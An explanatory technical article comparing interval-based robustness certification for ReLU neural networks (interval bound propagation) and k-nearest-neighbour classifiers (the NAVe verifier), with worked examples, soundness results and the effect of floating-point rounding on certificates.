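# Interval-based robustness certification: neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers compared

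## Boxes of permitted changes and what it means to certify them

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Certifying its robustness means proving that it gives the same correct label to all slightly altered versions of an input. Interval-based methods try to prove this by replacing each number in the input with an interval containing all its permitted values, carrying these intervals through the classifier's computation, and checking whether the resulting intervals allow any other label. Most of this work concerns neural networks, but a smaller, newer literature applies the idea to k-nearest-neighbour classifiers (kNN), which label a new input by a vote among the stored labelled examples closest to it.

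### Adversarial examples and the box around an input

The demand for proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ from correctly classified ones by a change too small to matter to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and they caused errors on every image for every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while optimised changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

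Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why small changes can fool a classifier. A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of n features by ε in whichever direction favours the wrong class, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a digit image of 784 pixels, with an average weight size of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score moves by 3.92, although no single pixel has visibly changed. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

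Years of defensive work have reduced the problem but not removed it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 defended models from the public catalogue RobustBench. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images, but 75.28% when a standard suite of attacks may change every colour value by up to 8/255.

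A proof needs a precise statement of which changes it covers. The set of all altered inputs that a certificate must cover is the perturbation region. In the usual setting it contains every input x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

The number ε is the radius; papers on nearest neighbours often write τ for it. Mathematicians call this region a ball in the maximum norm, or ℓ∞ norm, but its shape is a square in two dimensions, a cube in three and a box in general. For the input (0.5, 0.2) and a radius of 0.1, the region contains every point whose first feature lies in [0.4, 0.6] and whose second lies in [0.1, 0.3]. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) points out that membership splits into a separate condition on each coordinate. Intervals therefore describe the region exactly, using two numbers per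 feature. They fit other limits less well. For example, a cap on the Euclidean length of the change gives a round ball, and any box that encloses the ball also includes corners outside it.

Checking every point in the box is infeasible. Even with 8-bit pixels and a radius of one intensity step, each pixel can take up to three values, so for a 784-pixel image the box contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a 375-digit number.

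A classifier is stable on an input if it gives the same label everywhere in the perturbation region, and robust if that label is also correct. If a classifier labels a handwritten 7 and all its permitted alterations "1", it is stable on that image but not robust, because the label is wrong. Checking stability does not require the true label, which makes stability convenient to measure but also easy to overrate. For example, a program that labels every image "1" is stable on all inputs but, on a test set with ten equally common digits, robust on only a tenth of them.

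### The two classifiers

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with the ReLU function. An affine layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. The ReLU function, max(0, z), then replaces every negative value with zero. The last affine layer produces one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's output minus the rival's. If the output for "7" is 4.1 and the output for "1" is 2.6, the margin is 1.5. The network is robust on an input exactly when the margin against every rival stays above zero throughout the perturbation region, so certifying it means finding how low each margin can go in that region.

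A kNN classifier stores all its training points and has no weights or layers. To label a new input, it computes the distance to each stored point, selects the k closest and returns their most common label. The usual distances are the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between features, and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Only the order of the distances matters, so a program can skip the root. If the three closest points are labelled red, red and green, the label for k = 3 is red. If labels tie for the most votes, the formal treatment has the classifier return all of them as a set. Stability requires a single label, so a tie anywhere in the box rules it out. Users mostly choose a small odd k, which prevents ties when there are two classes but not when there are three. The procedure has nothing resembling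 a margin, and the label changes when one stored point overtakes another in the ranking and the swap alters the vote.

### Computing with intervals

Both classifiers consist of a few elementary operations, and each has a counterpart that takes intervals in and gives an interval out.

| Operation | Result | With [a, b] = [−1, 3] and [c, d] = [2, 5] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] | [1, 8] |
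| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] | [−6, 1] |
| w · [a, b] | [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, otherwise [wb, wa] | for w = −2: [−6, 2] |
| absolute value of [a, b] | [a, b] if a ≥ 0; [−b, −a] if b ≤ 0; otherwise [0, max(−a, b)] | [0, 3] |
| square of [a, b] | take the absolute value, then square both ends | [0, 9] |
| ReLU of [a, b] | [max(0, a), max(0, b)] | [0, 3] |

Subtraction pairs opposite ends of the two intervals, because the smallest difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. Multiplying an interval by a negative weight swaps its ends. Squaring has its own rule because a square is never negative. The square of [−1, 3] is [0, 9], but multiplying the interval by itself as if the two factors could differ would give [−3, 9]. A ReLU network requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication by a constant and ReLU. Distances require subtraction, absolute values or squares,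 and addition.

Running a whole program on intervals is an instance of abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s. The analyst picks an abstract domain, a family of simple sets that a computer can store and manipulate, and replaces each step of the program with a version that works on those sets. The new step's output set must contain every value that the original step could produce from the input set, but it may also contain others. Even a domain that records only whether a number is positive, negative or zero is enough to determine the sign of a product from the signs of its two factors, though not the sign of the sum of a positive and a negative number.

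Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that if every step over-approximates, so does the whole chain. If the input box covers the perturbation region, the output set therefore contains the result for every altered input. If that whole set corresponds to a single label, the classifier is stable over the region. Boxes require the least computation of the domains in common use. Zonotopes, which also record linear relations between quantities, require more.

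### Sound, complete and exact

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input on which the classifier is not stable. It is complete if, besides being sound, it certifies every input on which the classifier is stable. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, allow a verifier to return true, false or unknown. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, because it never certifies an input. How useful a sound verifier is therefore depends on how often it returns true or false.

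Exactness and completeness are different properties, and the distinction is particularly important in the kNN literature. A bound is exact if the computed range equals the true range. Let x vary over [0, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges [1, 4] for x + 1 and [2, 5] for x + 2. The first quantity is always smaller by one, but comparing the ranges cannot establish this because they overlap. A verifier that decides by such comparisons is therefore incomplete even if every range it computes is exact.

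Whether a network is certified as robust depends on its smallest margin over the box, and an algorithm that computes this minimum exactly is called complete. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the problem is NP-complete and that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the minimum, which still proves robustness whenever it is positive. The least computationally demanding of them is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the box through the network layer by layer. Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, achieve complete verification for kNN by dividing up the space around the input and analysing a graph of which stored points can come closer than others.

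When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the classifier may be unstable, or the bounds may simply have been too wide. Troxell and colleagues built test cases to expose the latter situation, with networks that are robust by construction. One of their designs, shrunk to a single number s between −2 and 2, has the margin

0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s).

Since s + 1 is larger than s, ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) is never negative, and the margin never falls below 0.5. The interval rules give [0, 3] for ReLU(s + 1) and [0, 2] for ReLU(s), hence [−2, 3] for their difference and [−1.5, 3.5] for the margin. Because the lower bound is negative, the verifier cannot certify the network, even though it is robust. The same problem affects networks trained in the ordinary way. According to Mirman and colleagues, verifiers can certify only a small percentage of the images that withstand attack on such a network.

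Attacks err in the opposite direction, by overestimating robustness. A successful attack disproves robustness by producing an altered input with a different label, but such an input may still exist when an attack fails. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, seemed to resist targeted attacks at radii up to 4/255 until Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) designed a better attack in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. An earlier attack that they adapted for comparison never made the model Qwen3-VL replace one object with another, at any radius they tried. Their own attack did so on the same model for 38.2% of image pairs at 4/255. Similarly, the 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is an upper bound on the share of robust images, and a stronger attack could lower it.

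Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this weakness to test verifiers in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks to mislabel 206 altered inputs chosen in advance while withstanding ordinary attacks, so that the planted errors would stay hidden. Any verifier that certifies one of these cases must contain a mistake. The test uncovered bugs in three well-known tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A new version of the benchmark appears in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), again with counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find.

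Attacks and certificates are most informative together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that an attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change and verification gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at a radius of 0.03 and a sound verifier certifies the input up to 0.01, the smallest harmful change is between 0.01 and 0.03.

The usual soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the additions, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks did. An interval certificate is therefore a proof about the mathematical model of a classifier, and it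 applies to the running program only if the analysis also covers how that program rounds.

Interval methods for networks and for kNN start from the same box, represent it exactly, and apply nearly the same rules, each exact when its inputs vary independently. For a network, the method propagates the box through each layer and ends with a few margins. For kNN, it computes the distance from the box to every stored point and must then rank the results. Where do the two methods begin to differ in precision and in the computation they need?

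## Interval bound propagation through a neural network

Interval bound propagation carries a box through a network layer by layer using only two rules, one for affine layers and one for activation functions such as ReLU. Later work builds on the formulation in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018).

### The two rules

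It helps to describe a box by its centre c and a list r of radii, one for each coordinate. At the input, c is the unaltered input and every radius is ε. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b from its input x, turns this box into one with

centre Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with the minus signs removed from its entries.

To see why, write an altered input as c + d, where each dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Unit i of the layer then outputs its value at the centre plus the sum of Wᵢⱼdⱼ over j. That sum is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as its weight, which gives the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. Reversing all the signs gives the minimum, which is the negative of that value. For example, take a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. Its centre is 2·1 − 3·0 + 1 = 3 and its radius is 2·0.1 + 3·0.1 = 0.5, so its interval is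 [2.5, 3.5].

All the radii entering the first layer equal ε, so a unit's new radius is ε times the sum of its absolute weights. This equals the shift ε·m·n that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. An attacker can achieve this shift, so the interval for each first-layer unit is exact.

For ReLU, the method applies the function to the endpoints c − r and c + r, which gives the exact range because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The same rule works for the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activation functions, which increase everywhere. Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are affine, so they use the same rule as other affine layers.

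Neither rule requires every input to have the same radius. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.95 with ε = 0.1 can range only over [0.85, 1], which has centre 0.925 and radius 0.075. The perturbation region is still a box, so the same calculation applies.

Each rule gives the exact range of a single unit if its inputs can vary independently. The pixels can, but hidden units generally cannot because they all depend on the same pixels, so the bounds become loose.

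### From the last box to a certificate

Certification requires a lower bound on the margin against every rival class. One can be found by computing an interval for each output and subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state the bound in this form. The bound is sound but loose, because it assumes that the last hidden layer can take the worst values for the correct class and the worst values for the rival at the same time.

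Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction with the last affine layer. Let w and v be the rows of weights that produce the outputs of the correct class and the rival, let p and q be their constants, and let h be the vector of values in the last hidden layer. The margin is

(w·h + p) − (v·h + q) = (w − v)·h + (p − q),

which is itself an affine function of h. If the box for h has centre c and radii r, the affine rule gives the lower bound

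(w − v)·c + (p − q) − |w − v|·r.

Subtracting separate intervals gives the same expression with |w| + |v| in place of |w − v|. Since |w − v| is never larger than |w| + |v| in any coordinate, merging never loosens the bound. The gain comes from hidden units whose weights to the two outputs have the same sign.

Suppose that h₁ lies in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], that the correct class has output 2h₁ + h₂, and that the rival has output h₁ + h₂. The separate output intervals are [2, 5] and [1, 3], so subtracting them gives a lower bound of 2 − 3 = −1 and no certificate. The merged margin is h₁, and its lower bound of 1 proves that the correct class always has the higher output. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, merging brought a small but consistent improvement, mostly in networks of limited capacity.

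The complete test for an input with a known label is then as follows.

1. Set the centre to the input and every radius to ε.
2. Pass the box through all layers except the last, using the affine rule and the endpoint rule in turn.
3. For each rival class, compute the merged lower bound on the margin.
4. Return "robust" if all these bounds are positive, and "unknown" otherwise.

To test stability, one puts the class that the network predicts for the unaltered input in the place of the correct class.

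### A robust input that the method cannot certify

Interval bound propagation can fail to certify a robust input even in a network with two hidden units. Let the input be (1, 0) and ε be 0.1. The hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each followed by ReLU, and the output is their sum. The network assigns the correct class if the output exceeds 1.7 and another class otherwise.

| Step | Interval bound propagation | True range |
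| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| x₂ | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| x₁ + x₂, after ReLU | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| x₁ − x₂, after ReLU | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| Output | [1.6, 2.4] | [1.8, 2.2] |

Both hidden units stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The output therefore ranges over [1.8, 2.2] and exceeds 1.7, so the input is robust. However, the method computes a lower bound of 1.6, so it returns "unknown".

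An output of 1.6 would require both hidden units to equal 0.8 at once. The first equals 0.8 only when x₂ is −0.1 and the second only when x₂ is 0.1, so the output cannot reach 1.6. The interval for each hidden unit is exact, but the intervals do not capture the units' dependence on a shared input. Merging the last layer does not help, because the network has a single output and the threshold is a constant.

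For small ε, the method's lower bound is 2 − 4ε and the true minimum is 2 − 2ε. The method can therefore certify this input for any ε below 0.075, which is half the input's true robustness radius of 0.15.

### What the calculation costs

An affine layer needs two matrix products, one of W with the centre and one of |W| with the radii. Using lower and upper endpoints would take four, because positive and negative weights use opposite ends of each interval. Gowal and colleagues therefore convert between the two descriptions at every activation, which takes little computation compared with the matrix products. Propagating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

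For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs, classifying an image takes 79,400 multiplications, and certifying one takes about 159,000. These counts don't depend on the number of training examples, because a trained network uses only its weights. The amount of computation for a kNN verifier does depend on that number, because a kNN classifier consists of its stored examples.

Graphics processors are built for large matrix products and can process the boxes for many inputs together, so interval bounds are quick to compute. Gowal and colleagues timed one training pass over the MNIST digits on a single graphics card. Ordinary training of a small network took 1.5 seconds, and training that also computed interval bounds took 3.5 seconds. Training on attacked images, with seven attack steps per image, took 8.5 seconds. Another method, which computes tighter bounds, took two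 minutes.

Because interval bounds take little computation, they can also certify networks that are too large for a complete verifier. The largest network in the same study had 1.8 million hidden units, and Gowal and colleagues reported only the interval bounds for it because a complete verifier was too slow.

### Three papers from 2018

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) brought abstract interpretation to deep networks, using boxes, zonotopes and more complicated shapes. It handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, far more than other tools of the time could. To apply ReLU, it split a shape where the value crosses zero, processed the two parts separately, and enclosed the results in one new shape. For a box, this gives the same answer as applying ReLU to the endpoints of each interval.

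In their main experiments, Gehr and colleagues used a narrower perturbation region than usual. Pixels within δ of full brightness could take any value from their current value up to white, and all other pixels stayed fixed. They tested ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 at six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085, giving 60 robustness checks for each network.

On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 cases and none with δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved 43. The gap was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network of the same design, where boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35. The MNIST result was poor given how few pixels could change, and it gave little reason to expect boxes to become the standard tool.

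Interval bounds became useful when researchers began to train networks to suit them. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018), better known by the name of its system, DiffAI, used abstract interpretation during training as well as afterwards. It offered several ways to carry shapes through a layer, trading precision against speed. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues dropped the more precise shapes and trained with boxes alone, using a different loss, the merged last layer and a perturbation region that grew gradually during training.

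They also moved to the full perturbation region, in which every pixel may change. They trained MNIST networks for radii from 0.1 to 0.4 and CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 and 8/255. The radius was 0.01 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 1/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the leading methods of certified training still compute their bounds by IBP.

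### When the computer rounds

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) explains that rounding, which the usual soundness proofs ignore, can undermine a certificate. The network runs on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so its output may differ slightly from the one in the proof. Rounding may also make the verifier's bound slightly wrong.

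Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these small differences to produce false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on networks for MNIST (ε = 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 2/255). They first dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the altered image with the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by around 10⁻⁷. Each of the 320 trials paired one of 64 images with one of five standard ways to compute a convolution. In 82 trials, the running network gave the altered image a different label, although the verifier had certified that this could not happen. The convolution method with the largest rounding errors failed most often.

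Incomplete verifiers are partly protected from this attack because their bounds are usually too loose by more than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard tested CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network, on their 32 MNIST images. It certified 29 of the originals but none of the dimmed versions that MIPVerify had wrongly certified. IBP's bounds are even looser, so the attack should rarely work against it on ordinary networks.

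That protection disappears when an attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one score is always zero in exact arithmetic and is compared with a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors when it ran could raise the first score above the second. The attacker can then rescale both scores so that they look normal.

Verifiers usually handle rounding error with outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up whenever they do not fit the number format. With three digits, [1.6004, 2.3996] becomes [1.60, 2.40], which still contains the original interval. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents a zonotope verifier, DeepZ, and describes it as sound for floating-point arithmetic. In IBP, the verifier must also allow for rounding in the merged last layer, because it subtracts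 weights where the network subtracts finished outputs, and the two calculations can round differently.

Szász and colleagues proved that an interval computed with outward rounding always encloses the result of exact arithmetic. It also encloses the result of the running network if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and format as the network does, but otherwise the guarantee can fail. For example, double precision can represent 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1. Evaluating 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right gives exact intermediate results, so an interval calculation returns [2, 2]. A computer that instead evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the interval.

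Real systems do change the order of operations. One of the networks that Szász and colleagues built to exploit this labelled 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly when a graphics card processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when the same card and software processed them one at a time. Bound propagation stays sound if the order is fixed and the verifier follows it, but graphics processors often vary the order to save time. Jia and Rinard suggest instead restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps that are coarse enough for the program to round away every accumulated error.

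Rounding is a minor concern for a network that its owner trained in the usual way, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source. Murray studied certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. On three ordinarily trained networks, false certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the standard radii found none. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the addition in the output layer. Accuracy hardly changed, but the search now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates at the standard radius. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

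Allowing for rounding can greatly reduce the number of inputs a verifier proves robust. In double precision, it lost no certificates in Murray's tests. Single precision is the more common format for running networks, and there the loss was large for GPUPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network and adds an allowance for rounding at every product. The share of CIFAR-10 test images that GPUPoly proved robust fell from 41.26% to 0.02%, and a more lenient allowance raised it only to 3%. On MNIST the share fell from 97.09% to 90.46%. These results are not for IBP, but outward rounding in IBP also widens the bounds at each operation, so the widening grows with the size of the network.

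Rounding also affects kNN, where it can reverse the order of two stored points that lie at almost the same distance from the input.

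## Interval verification of a nearest-neighbour classifier

A kNN classifier uses distances only to find the k stored points nearest the input. To certify it, a verifier must determine which stored points could be among the k nearest for any input in the box. NAVe, the abstract verifier that Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella introduced in *Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023), starts with an interval of distances for each stored point. It uses these intervals to compute how many votes each label could receive, and it returns every label that could win.

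### The five steps

NAVe handles the Minkowski distances. For a whole number p, the Minkowski distance between x and y is the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ over all features. This family includes the two usual distances, Manhattan (p = 1) and Euclidean (p = 2). NAVe computes the sum without taking the root.

1. Bound the distance from the box to every stored point. If the unaltered input and the stored point differ by gᵢ in feature i, then over the box this difference ranges from max(0, gᵢ − ε) to gᵢ + ε. Raising both ends to the power p and adding up the features gives the interval of distances.
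2. Order the stored points by the lower ends of their intervals, smallest first.
3. Give each label an interval of possible votes, by going through the points in this order.
4. Raise the lower ends of the vote intervals where possible, using the fact that the votes add up to k.
5. Return every label that could still have the most votes.

The third step relies on the dominance test. One stored point is certainly nearer than another if the upper end of its distance interval is strictly below the lower end of the other's. The inequality must be strict because at equal distances either point could be ranked first.

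All vote intervals start at [0, 0], and NAVe processes the first k points one by one. A point's vote for its label is certain if the point passes the dominance test against every remaining point with a different label, and both ends of the label's interval then rise by one. Otherwise the vote is only possible, and only the upper end rises by one. Remaining points with the same label do not need to be tested, because if one of them replaces the point, the vote still goes to that label.

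If there are fewer than k certain votes, points further down the order might still be among the k nearest, so NAVe continues through every later point that could come before one of the first k. Each adds one possible vote to its label, unless the label has already reached its maximum, which is k minus the certain votes of all other labels. Because of the order from the second step, once the lower end of a point's interval exceeds the upper ends of the first k, the same holds for all later points, so NAVe can stop.

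The fourth step uses subtraction to find the fewest votes a label can receive. If all other labels together can receive at most U of the k votes, the label must receive at least k − U. Suppose k = 7 and the two labels have the vote intervals [2, 4] and [1, 3]. The second label can receive at most three votes, so the first must receive at least four. The first can receive at most four, so the second must receive at least three. The intervals shrink to [4, 4] and [3, 3], and the first label wins.

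In the last step, NAVe discards a label if the upper bound on its votes is below another label's lower bound, because the other label is then certain to get more votes. It also discards a label whose upper bound is below k divided by the number of labels, rounded up, because the winner always gets at least that many votes.

### Three stored points

Fassina and colleagues illustrate the method with the input (2, 4), a radius of 1 and the Manhattan distance. In the resulting box, the first feature ranges over [1, 3] and the second over [3, 5]. Three stored points are relevant to the example.

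| Stored point | Label | First feature's difference | Second feature's difference | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 5) | red | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| (8, 4) | red | [5, 7] | [0, 1] | [5, 8] |
| (9, 4) | green | [6, 8] | [0, 1] | [6, 9] |

For k = 1, the point (1, 5) is never more than 4 away, while the others are always at least 5 away. Red has one certain vote and green has none, so NAVe returns only red and proves stability.

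For k = 2, (1, 5) again gives red a certain vote. The next point, (8, 4), is also red, but its interval [5, 8] overlaps the green point's [6, 9], so both points' votes are only possible. Red ends with [1, 2] votes and green with [0, 1]. These intervals allow a tie at one vote each, so NAVe returns both labels and proves nothing.

The classifier is in fact stable for k = 2. The first feature of every altered input is at most 3, so the red point at (8, 4) is always exactly 1 nearer than the point at (9, 4). The two intervals do not show this because they do not record that both distances depend on the same input.

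For k = 3, the overlap does not affect the classification, because all three points vote whatever their order. The third step still treats the vote of (8, 4) as only possible, so it gives red [1, 2] and green [1, 1]. The fourth step narrows red's interval to [2, 2], because green can take at most one of the three votes and red must therefore have at least two. NAVe returns only red.

A larger k can therefore be easier to certify than a smaller one. Certification depends on whether an overlap crosses the boundary between the k-th point and the next one, and whether the points on either side have different labels. If (9, 4) were red as well, NAVe would also certify the input for k = 2.

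### What the theorems guarantee

Fassina and colleagues prove that, for any two boxes, the interval calculation of the Minkowski distance without its root returns exactly the set of distances between points in one box and points in the other. A stored point counts as a box of zero width.

The proof uses the fact that interval subtraction, absolute value, powers of non-negative numbers and addition each return the exact range when their inputs vary independently. The inputs vary independently here because each feature of the altered input enters a given distance only once, so chaining these operations gives the exact range of that distance. In the example, the altered inputs (1, 5) and (3, 3) are at distances 0 and 4 from the first stored point, so the distance reaches both ends of [0, 4].

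Interval bound propagation has no comparable guarantee beyond the first layer, because later layers combine hidden units that depend on the same pixels. A distance calculation has no second layer because it only computes one term per feature and adds the terms, however many features there are. NAVe loses precision only afterwards, when it compares distances and counts votes.

The second theorem establishes soundness, meaning that the set of labels NAVe returns for a box contains every label that kNN returns for any input in the box. A set with one label therefore proves stability. It also rules out ties, because a tie would put a second label in the set.

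The reverse does not hold, as the example shows for k = 2, so NAVe is sound but incomplete. It stays sound with any method of bounding distances that never excludes a possible value. It can also run on zonotopes, which keep some of the links between distances that intervals lose.

A certificate is harder to obtain when the box includes many inputs that an attacker cannot produce. If the attacker may change two features by a total of at most 1, for example, such inputs fill half the area of the smallest box that contains all the permitted ones.

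The same bounds extend to regression, where kNN predicts a number from the values stored with the nearest points, often as an average that gives closer points more weight. Instead of counting votes, a verifier uses interval arithmetic to compute the average over all points that could be among the k nearest, which gives a range containing every possible prediction.

The amount of computation in the first step grows with the number of stored points times the number of features. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, NAVe computes about 47 million feature intervals per certificate, compared with about 159,000 multiplications for the small network in the previous section. NAVe then keeps the distances in a heap, a data structure that yields the smallest remaining entry quickly. It usually needs only the first few, so it does not have to sort the whole list.

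### Precision lost in the vote count

Vote intervals are a second source of imprecision, separate from the overlap of distances. Each interval gives the fewest and the most votes a label could receive, but not how the labels' votes depend on each other. When one place among the k nearest could go to either of two labels, exactly one of them receives that vote, but their separate intervals also allow both or neither to receive it.

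Suppose that k = 7 and that the data have four labels. Red, blue and green have two certain votes each, and the last vote goes to either red or blue. The vote intervals are [2, 3] for red, [2, 3] for blue and [2, 2] for green. Either red or blue always has three votes, so green never wins. However, the intervals also allow two votes for each of these three labels, which adds up to six votes instead of seven. NAVe therefore returns green along with red and blue. The fourth step does not help, because it raises a label's lower end only when the other labels' upper ends leave more votes than that lower end.

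In that case the extra label makes no difference, since the classifier may really be unstable between red and blue. In other cases the vote count alone prevents a certificate. Suppose again that k = 7, with three labels. Five stored points, three red and two green, have well-separated distances and are certain to be the nearest five. The next candidates are two blue points, each with the distance interval [9, 14], a red point with [10, 11] and a green point with [12, 13]. All other points are more than 14 away. This red point is always nearer than the green one with [12, 13], so only three outcomes are possible for the last two places.

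| Last two places | Red votes | Green votes | Blue votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both blue points | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The red point and a blue point | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The red point and the green point | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Red wins in every case, but NAVe returns both red and green. It computes vote intervals of [3, 4] for red, [2, 3] for green and [0, 2] for blue, which allow red and green to tie at three votes each. This tie is impossible because green can get its third vote only when red gets its fourth. The dominance test has already established the fact behind this dependency, but the vote intervals do not preserve it. Checking the total number of votes would not rule out the tie either, because three red votes, three green votes and one blue vote add up to the required seven.

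The exact verifier of Ranzato and colleagues avoids this loss by using the possible orders of the points instead of separate vote counts. They report that earlier, incomplete methods for kNN leave many robust inputs uncertified.

### Features that are categories

Many datasets contain features such as colour or gender, whose values are categories without a numerical order. Programs usually convert them to numbers by one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature that has q categories with q features. The feature for the object's category is 1 and the others are 0. With the colours red, green and blue, a red object has the code (1, 0, 0).

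This conversion works poorly with boxes because exactly one of the three new features must equal 1, and a box cannot represent a dependency between features. If the perturbation region allows any colour, the smallest box gives each new feature the interval [0, 1]. That box also contains (1, 1, 1), which would mean an object of all three colours at once, and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which does not correspond to any colour.

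In an example from Fassina and colleagues, two stored objects are red, one with size 1 and label A, the other with size 3 and label B. The altered input may have any colour and any size from 0 to 1. Because both stored objects are red, the input's colour adds the same amount to both distances, so the object of size 1 is always nearer and 1NN always returns A. But the Manhattan distances from the box to the two objects are [0, 4] and [2, 6], which overlap, so NAVe returns both labels.

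The remedy is to split the region by category and verify each part separately.

| Colour of the altered input | Distance to the object of size 1 | Distance to the object of size 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | [0, 1] | [2, 3] |
| Green | [2, 3] | [4, 5] |
| Blue | [2, 3] | [4, 5] |

In every row the first interval lies strictly below the second. NAVe collects the labels from all the parts, finds only A, and certifies the input. It can stop early if the collected labels include every label in the data, because the remaining parts cannot add new labels.

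The number of parts grows exponentially with the number of categorical features that may change. If p such features have up to m categories each, there are up to mᵖ parts, so five features with ten categories each can give 100,000. A user can limit the number of parts by splitting only some of the features and treating the rest as ordinary numbers, which keeps the method sound but makes it less precise.

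If the permitted changes affect only categories, each part contains a single input. Verification then means running the ordinary classifier on every combination of categories, and the answer is exact. This case arises in checks of individual fairness, the requirement that a classifier treat similar people alike. For example, a test of whether a prediction depends on gender varies the gender, fixes everything else and checks whether the classifier is stable over the resulting region. A broader test also lets the numerical features vary by up to ε, and NAVe's answer is then again a sound approximation.

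### Moving the training points instead of the input

An attacker may also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. Suppose the input stays fixed and the attacker can change every feature of every stored point by up to ε. For kNN with interval distances, this gives the same bounds as changing every feature of the input by up to ε.

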